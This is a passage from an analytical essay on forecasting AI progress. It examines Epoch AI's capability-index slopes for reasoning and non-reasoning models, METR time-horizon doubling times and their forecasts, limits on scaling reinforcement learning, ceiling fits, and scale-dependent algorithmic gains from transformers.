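The rule for sorting the models is crude. Epoch AI classifies every model up to GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, as non-reasoning, apart from seven named exceptions, and every later model as reasoning. GPT-4.1 therefore counts as a reasoning model, although it answers directly. This doesn't affect the reasoning line, because GPT-4.1 didn't set a record. But the rule also ends the non-reasoning line in early 2025, so we can't tell from it whether direct-answer models would have kept gaining 6 points a year.

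A bigger problem is the starting date. GPT-4 is the first of the ten non-reasoning models, and it held the record for almost a year before Claude 3 Opus passed it by 0.3 points in February 2024. Without GPT-4, the same line rises 10.8 points a year instead of 6.4, and reasoning models improve only 1.3 times as fast as the others instead of 2.2 times.

It is hard to say which figure is better. A fit that leaves out the quiet year after GPT-4 overstates how fast direct-answer models improved from 2023 to 2025. But GPT-4 was exceptional, and a trend that starts with an exceptional model tends to look flat. Its score is also uncertain, with a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1. Epoch AI puts the March 2023 version of GPT-4 at 126.2 and the June version at 121.9. If the March version had also scored 122, the slope would be 8.2. So the slope of 14 is fairly solid, but the slope of 6 isn't. This matters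 little for forecasting reasoning models, because with a true difference of eight points a year, the earlier weighting formula would give the old slope less than 1% of the weight.

In November 2026 Epoch AI switched the ECI to a Bayesian statistical method, which gives each model a range of plausible scores with probabilities attached. Epoch AI's description of the method doesn't include new slopes, so the slopes of 14 and 6 still refer to the old scores. Both versions fix Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so the rise between those two models can't change, but the gaps between scores outside that range could widen or narrow. In an earlier round of revisions, GPT-5.2 gained 1.3 points and Gemini 3 Pro lost 0.9. Shifts of that size would move the reasoning slope by less than a point a year, though a new method could have a larger effect than new data.

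### The speed-up may have started too early

If reasoning models caused the acceleration, it should begin when they arrive. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI estimated the starting date from data up to December 2025. It fitted two lines that meet at a break to 17 record-setting models. The best-fitting break was 8 April 2024, when the slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The bent line had a lower AIC than a straight one (43.6 compared with 48.8), so its better fit justified the extra parameters.

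The 90% interval for the break runs from March 2023 to 19 August 2024. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September, more than three weeks after the interval ends.

Part of the mismatch probably comes from the shape of the curve. Epoch AI required the two lines to meet, so this fit can't include a jump. Suppose that the September 2026 lines are right and reasoning models brought a jump of 4.7 points as well as a steeper slope. Extended backwards, the lines cross

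4.7 / (14.2 − 6.4) ≈ 0.6 years

before the first reasoning models, which is early February 2024. A fit that can't jump has to start climbing early to reach the right level later. An April break is about what we would expect from a jump in September.

That explanation doesn't account for everything, because direct-answer models also sped up in early 2024. Their best ECI rose by 3.5 points between Claude 3 Opus in February and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June, or about 11 points a year. No reasoning model was available at that time. Competition may have contributed more, since several companies were catching up with GPT-4 at once.

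Time horizons don't show a clean jump with the first reasoning models either. In the METR data that Epoch AI used, o1-preview had a horizon of 22 minutes, only slightly longer than the 19 minutes of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024. Six weeks later, a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which still answered directly, reached 30 minutes. Epoch AI found the best break for this series in October 2024, with a speed-up of 40%. That date fits reasoning models better than April does, but the speed-up is much smaller than the roughly 85% on the ECI.

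Agreement between the ECI and the time horizons would be more convincing if they were independent. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, argues that people choose benchmarks partly in response to the models they have, so a shared quirk of measurement could produce the 2024 acceleration in both series. The ECI could have such a quirk because, as Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges, developers can train models to do well on particular benchmarks, which would make their ECI scores too high. If developers started doing this more in 2024, measured progress would speed up more than real progress. The WeirdML V2 results are consistent with this explanation, but equally consistent with the one about trainable skills.

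The cause is less important to a forecaster who only wants to predict next year's ECI, because a measurement quirk that persists will also affect next year's scores. It becomes important when someone uses the ECI to predict what AI will do outside the tests.

### Time horizons from three starting dates

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gives three doubling times from one table of results, depending on the first year included. The table below converts each doubling time of *T* days to an annual growth factor of 2^(365/*T*). It also shows what each growth rate predicts for the next two notable results, starting from Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025 and which has a horizon of 320 minutes in METR's January table.

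| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Forecast for Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Forecast for Claude Mythos Preview, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 6.9 hours | About 8 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 7.8 hours | About 10 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 9.4 hours | About 14 hours |
| METR's measurement | | | About 12 hours | At least 16 hours |

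The shortest window gave the closest forecast both times, but that forecast was still too low. The longest window starts with GPT-2, whose horizon was about two seconds. Models limited to tasks of a few seconds probably improve for different reasons than models that can work for hours, so the case for dropping the earliest systems seems strong here.

Two results are a weak test, though, and the measurements are very noisy. METR's original estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 289 minutes, with an interval from under two hours to more than twenty. If the true value had been eight hours, all three rates would have predicted 10 hours or more for Claude Opus 4.6, and the 89-day rate's prediction would have been too high.

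In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026), METR reported a correction that cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. This has little effect on the trend. Lowering only the last point by 20% removes about a third of a doubling from the nearly eight between early 2024 and late 2025, which lengthens the doubling time from 89 days to roughly 93.

Other estimates from 2026 are slower. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for the horizon at which models succeed 80% of the time. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead use 4 to 4.5 months in their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026). Both are close to the 131-day figure, as is a rough conversion from the ECI. Epoch AI noted that five points on the index corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon when the index was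 launched, so 14 points a year is 2.8 doublings, or one every 130 days. That conversion may have changed since then, but 89 days now looks like the fast end of the range.

Better measurements would settle this, but METR's tasks are now too short to provide them. If a model completes most of the longest tasks, the length at which it would succeed half the time is beyond the range of the tasks, so the estimate depends on a few failures and the assumed shape of the curve fitted to its success rates. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In June, METR published figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and described them as not robust.

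Starting from 16 hours in March 2026, the three doubling times give horizons of roughly 30, 45 and 70 hours by early October. By then the forecasts differ enough to be worth testing, but all three horizons are outside the range that METR can measure well.

### Why the faster rate might not last

Reinforcement learning started from a small base, which could have made the speed-up temporary. Epoch AI roughly estimates that this stage used about 10% as much compute as the main training run for o3, and between 10% and 100% as much for Grok 4 three months later. While the stage is that small, scaling it up adds little to total compute. If the main run uses 1 unit of compute and reinforcement learning uses 0.1, multiplying the second by ten raises the total from 1.1 to 2, a factor of 1.8. Multiplying it by ten again raises the total from 2 to 11, a factor of 5.5.

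If total compute keeps growing fivefold a year and the main run doesn't grow, the first tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute takes less than five months and the second takes more than a year. Any progress from scaling up reinforcement learning should therefore slow once it takes a large share of the compute budget.

Developers were near that point in mid-2025, if the estimate for Grok 4 is roughly right. But GPT-6 Astra was still on the 14-point line fourteen months later, and the effect has not appeared in the ECI so far. Better methods or more computation per answer may have compensated for it, or it may be delayed.

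Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves does little to test this worry. Five of the curves can only accelerate, and none of the eight levels off at a ceiling. The bent line and the separate lines could have fit a lower slope, but only after progress had slowed.

In early 2026, a group at the Wharton School fitted a curve with a ceiling to METR's time horizons and forecast that the horizons would soon level off. METR then added Claude Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours. Scott Alexander uses the Wharton forecast as the example in his essay on sigmoids.

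A small measurement error can move the ceiling of a logistic curve a long way. If *s* is the fraction by which the curve has fallen short of its early exponential, *y* its current value and *a* its ceiling, then

*s* = *y* / *a*, and therefore *a* = *y* / *s*.

If the last data point is 20% below the exponential, the implied ceiling is only five times the current horizon, which a trend with an 89-day doubling time would reach in about seven months. If it is 10% below, the ceiling is ten times the current horizon. METR's March correction alone was as large as 20% for some models, and the uncertainty around a single model is much larger, so ordinary noise can easily lead a forecaster to predict an imminent ceiling.

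Lindy's law, applied to a speed-up that began in late 2024, would give the faster trend about two more years.

### Gains that depend on scale

Transformers divided neural network history before reasoning models did. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, studied the move to transformers from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time. They wanted to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had reduced the training compute needed to reach the same result by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

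They removed the main innovations of the period one by one from small models and measured how much worse the models became. Together, these innovations accounted for less than a 10-fold gain. Other improvements from the literature multiplied that by less than 10, so the total was under 100-fold. Over eleven years, a 22,000-fold gain is a factor of 2.5 a year, compared with 1.5 for a 100-fold gain.

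Most of the missing gain came from scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes and found that transformers improved faster as compute grew. To see what this does, let *E* be the part of a model's error that more compute can remove, with

*E* = *A*₁*C*^(−*α*₁) for LSTMs, and *E* = *A*₂*C*^(−*α*₂) for transformers,

where *C* is training compute and *α*₂ is larger than *α*₁. An LSTM matches a transformer trained with compute *C* only if it gets *G* times as much compute. Setting the two errors equal gives

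*G* = (*A*₁/*A*₂)^(1/*α*₁) × *C*^(*α*₂/*α*₁ − 1)

so the advantage of the transformer keeps growing with *C*. If *α*₂ were 1.25 times *α*₁, to take an invented figure, *G* would rise tenfold each time compute rose by a factor of 10,000. When Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the largest models and added the other innovations, they could account for a gain of 6,930 times, and the change from LSTMs to transformers supplied most of it.

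Their experiments used small models, so the result for large ones assumes that the measured difference in exponents holds over many powers of ten. A small error in *α*₂/*α*₁ would change *G* a lot. The qualitative finding, that the gap between the two designs grows with scale, is more reliable, and it complicates the choice of a starting date. A forecaster in 2018 who compared the designs on small models would have seen a modest level shift and might well have kept the LSTM data. At the scale of GPT-4, the same change of method looks like a much steeper trend.

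Gundlach and colleagues didn't test reasoning models. If training a model to reason also improves larger models more than smaller ones, part of the 14 points a year depends on compute continuing to grow. A forecaster using the earlier formula *b* = *kg* + *r* then couldn't treat better methods as a separate *r* that continues after growth in compute slows.
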